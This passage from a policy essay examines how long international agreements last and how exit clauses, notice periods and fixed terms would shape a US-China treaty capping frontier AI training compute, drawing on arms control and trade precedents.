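Koremenos tested her explanation on a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, 76 of which included the United States. Separate teams recorded what each agreement provided and how uncertain its circumstances were. The American executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. This is good evidence that intended length explains part of Nyarko's result, but she did not repeat his analysis controlling for it, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain.

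Nyarko argues in defence that an expiry date can itself be a sign of unreliability, because a government that doubts its partner may prefer a short agreement. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, accepts that this sometimes happens but doubts that anyone can tell how often. He adds that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, or both governments may have replaced it with a better one. The list can also include agreements that a government has been violating for years.

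Selection could also explain why treaties last longer. Presidents and senators may save the treaty process for arrangements they expect to matter for decades, and those would last longer even if the Senate's vote had no effect. About a fifth of the multilateral agreements in Nyarko's data are treaties, a far higher share than among the agreements with any single country, and a text that many governments have accepted is harder to replace. Nyarko's controls for subject and partner account for some of this, but they cannot separate an important arms agreement from a minor one.

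Swaine also questions who chooses whether an agreement becomes a treaty. As an example of a foreign government insisting on a treaty, Nyarko cites the 2002 agreement in which Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to cut their nuclear forces. Swaine replies that Russia wanted a binding promise, and that American senators were the ones who demanded a treaty, as they had for SALT II. If senators usually make the choice, foreign governments can learn little from a treaty's long life about how serious the president was.

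The data also stop in 2012, before Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties and gave notice of withdrawal from the UN climate convention, all of which the Senate had approved. Three cases do not overturn an average based on thousands of agreements, but these treaties resemble AI limits more closely than a typical extradition or tax treaty does, because one of the two main American parties had come to oppose them.

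### What leaving costs

Leaving an agreement can damage relations with its other members. In a working paper based on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt finds that after a country leaves a treaty, the other members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. He argues that the damage comes from direct experience of the withdrawal, so countries outside the treaty react less.

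If the agreement were with China alone, the risk of making future agreements harder to reach would be a weak deterrent to leaving. Only China would have experienced the withdrawal, and a president who had decided to leave might not want many more agreements with Beijing. If American allies had also joined, withdrawal would damage relations with governments the president was more likely to need.

### Exit clauses

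The text of an agreement can affect how long it lasts as much as its legal form does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines the exit provisions of eight existing agreements on weapons and the environment, then proposes terms for an AI agreement. The existing provisions mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. None of the eight agreements specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose.

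Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a cap on training compute. He proposes a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

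| Agreement | Term | Notice to leave | Must the leaving government give a reason? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | Two years | No | Japan's notice in 1934 ended it for every member |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | Yes, a threat to its "supreme interests" | The United States left in 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Yes, as above | Expired in 2009 |
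| UN climate convention (1992) | Unlimited | One year | No | The US withdrawal takes effect in February 2027 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Yes, as above | Expired in February 2026 |
| Finke's AI proposal | Five years, plus two if members agree | Four months | Yes, extraordinary circumstances | Not yet negotiated |

The "supreme interests" clause lets a government withdraw if it states that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put those interests at risk. The government makes that judgement itself, so the clause is less strict than it looks. When Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, he said publicly that it kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Russia called his decision a mistake but could not prevent it. AI changes so quickly that a president could cite an extraordinary event in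 almost any year.

Other members sometimes refuse to accept a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended the decision one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The United States and several other governments still regard North Korea as bound by the treaty, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

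An agreement could also omit an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally cannot leave such an agreement unless the other members consent, the members intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would prefer an AI agreement without an exit clause if every country capable of frontier development had joined, but he includes one because a country outside the agreement might catch up. An American president would have a more immediate reason to want one, because senators would probably not approve limits on a major industry if the country could never lawfully leave the agreement.

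### New START and the fixed term

If AI limits have a fixed term, a later president can let them expire without giving notice, explaining the decision or defying a law against withdrawal. To keep the limits, the president would have to persuade the other government to renew them.

Biden and Putin extended New START by five years, the maximum the text allowed, two days before it was due to expire in February 2021. Biden did not need a Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension clause along with the rest of the treaty in 2010. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed no second extension and expired in February 2026.

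An AI agreement could allow several short renewals, which the Senate or both houses would approve in advance. Presidents could then renew it without needing the votes of 67 senators each time. The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA uses another method, which the Congressional Research Service calls joint review. It lasts 16 years, but the United States, Mexico and Canada must meet after six years to decide whether to extend it. If they disagree, they have ten more years to settle their differences before it ends.

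Ten years would be far too long for a training cap, but governments would benefit from deciding well before an agreement ends whether to extend it. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing to train larger models. A review two years before the end of a five-year agreement would give the governments time to respond, perhaps by tightening limits on new data centres.

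A short agreement can still be a serious commitment. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas for a few years because they knew they could renegotiate them. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos argues that Brazil and its faster-growing African competitors could never have agreed on permanent shares. A permanent cap on AI training would be hard to negotiate for a similar reason, because neither Washington nor Beijing knows who will lead in AI five years from now.

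### What six months means for AI

A notice period keeps a country bound by an agreement while others prepare for its exit. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and building and deploying new missiles took years more. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended in August 2019. But it did not send a new land-based launcher for such missiles to Asia until April 2024, which gave China and Russia more than four years to adjust.

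A country that left an AI agreement could exceed the cap very soon after the notice period ended. It would have to obey the cap for six months, but unless the agreement prohibited this, it could spend that time building data centres, buying chips and collecting training data. On the worked example's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could then pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours, 10²⁵ in just over a day and 10²⁷ in about 116 days. With a lower cap, the other government would therefore depend more on the notice period for warning.

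A six-month notice period would also last almost as long as the American lead in AI, which Finke assumes is about seven months over Chinese developers. If training methods kept improving at their recent rate, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP of training when a president gave notice would take only about 58 percent as much six months later, when the country could exceed the cap.

Finke chooses a four-month notice period for withdrawal because of the time it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins construction. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could leave before the outsider was ready. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

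A four-month notice period protects the country that leaves. In a two-party agreement, China would be more worried about the United States leaving first, and four months might not be enough for Chinese developers to respond if American companies had spent that time preparing. A longer period would protect China better but would leave both countries exposed if a country outside the agreement advanced quickly. Negotiators could reduce this problem by allowing a shorter notice period when a third country came close to the cap and requiring a longer one otherwise. Inspectors would then need good information about countries that had not admitted them.

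The governments could also make departure gradual. For example, a country that gave notice might have to accept inspectors for another year, or raise its own ceiling only in steps. But once it had left, the other government could do little to enforce those promises except retaliate.

American law could slow a withdrawal more effectively than the agreement's text could. If Congress put the training cap into law and did not make it expire with the agreement, a president who withdrew would free Chinese companies from the cap while American companies stayed bound by it. To avoid that, the president would first have to persuade Congress to repeal the cap, and 41 senators could block the repeal with a filibuster.
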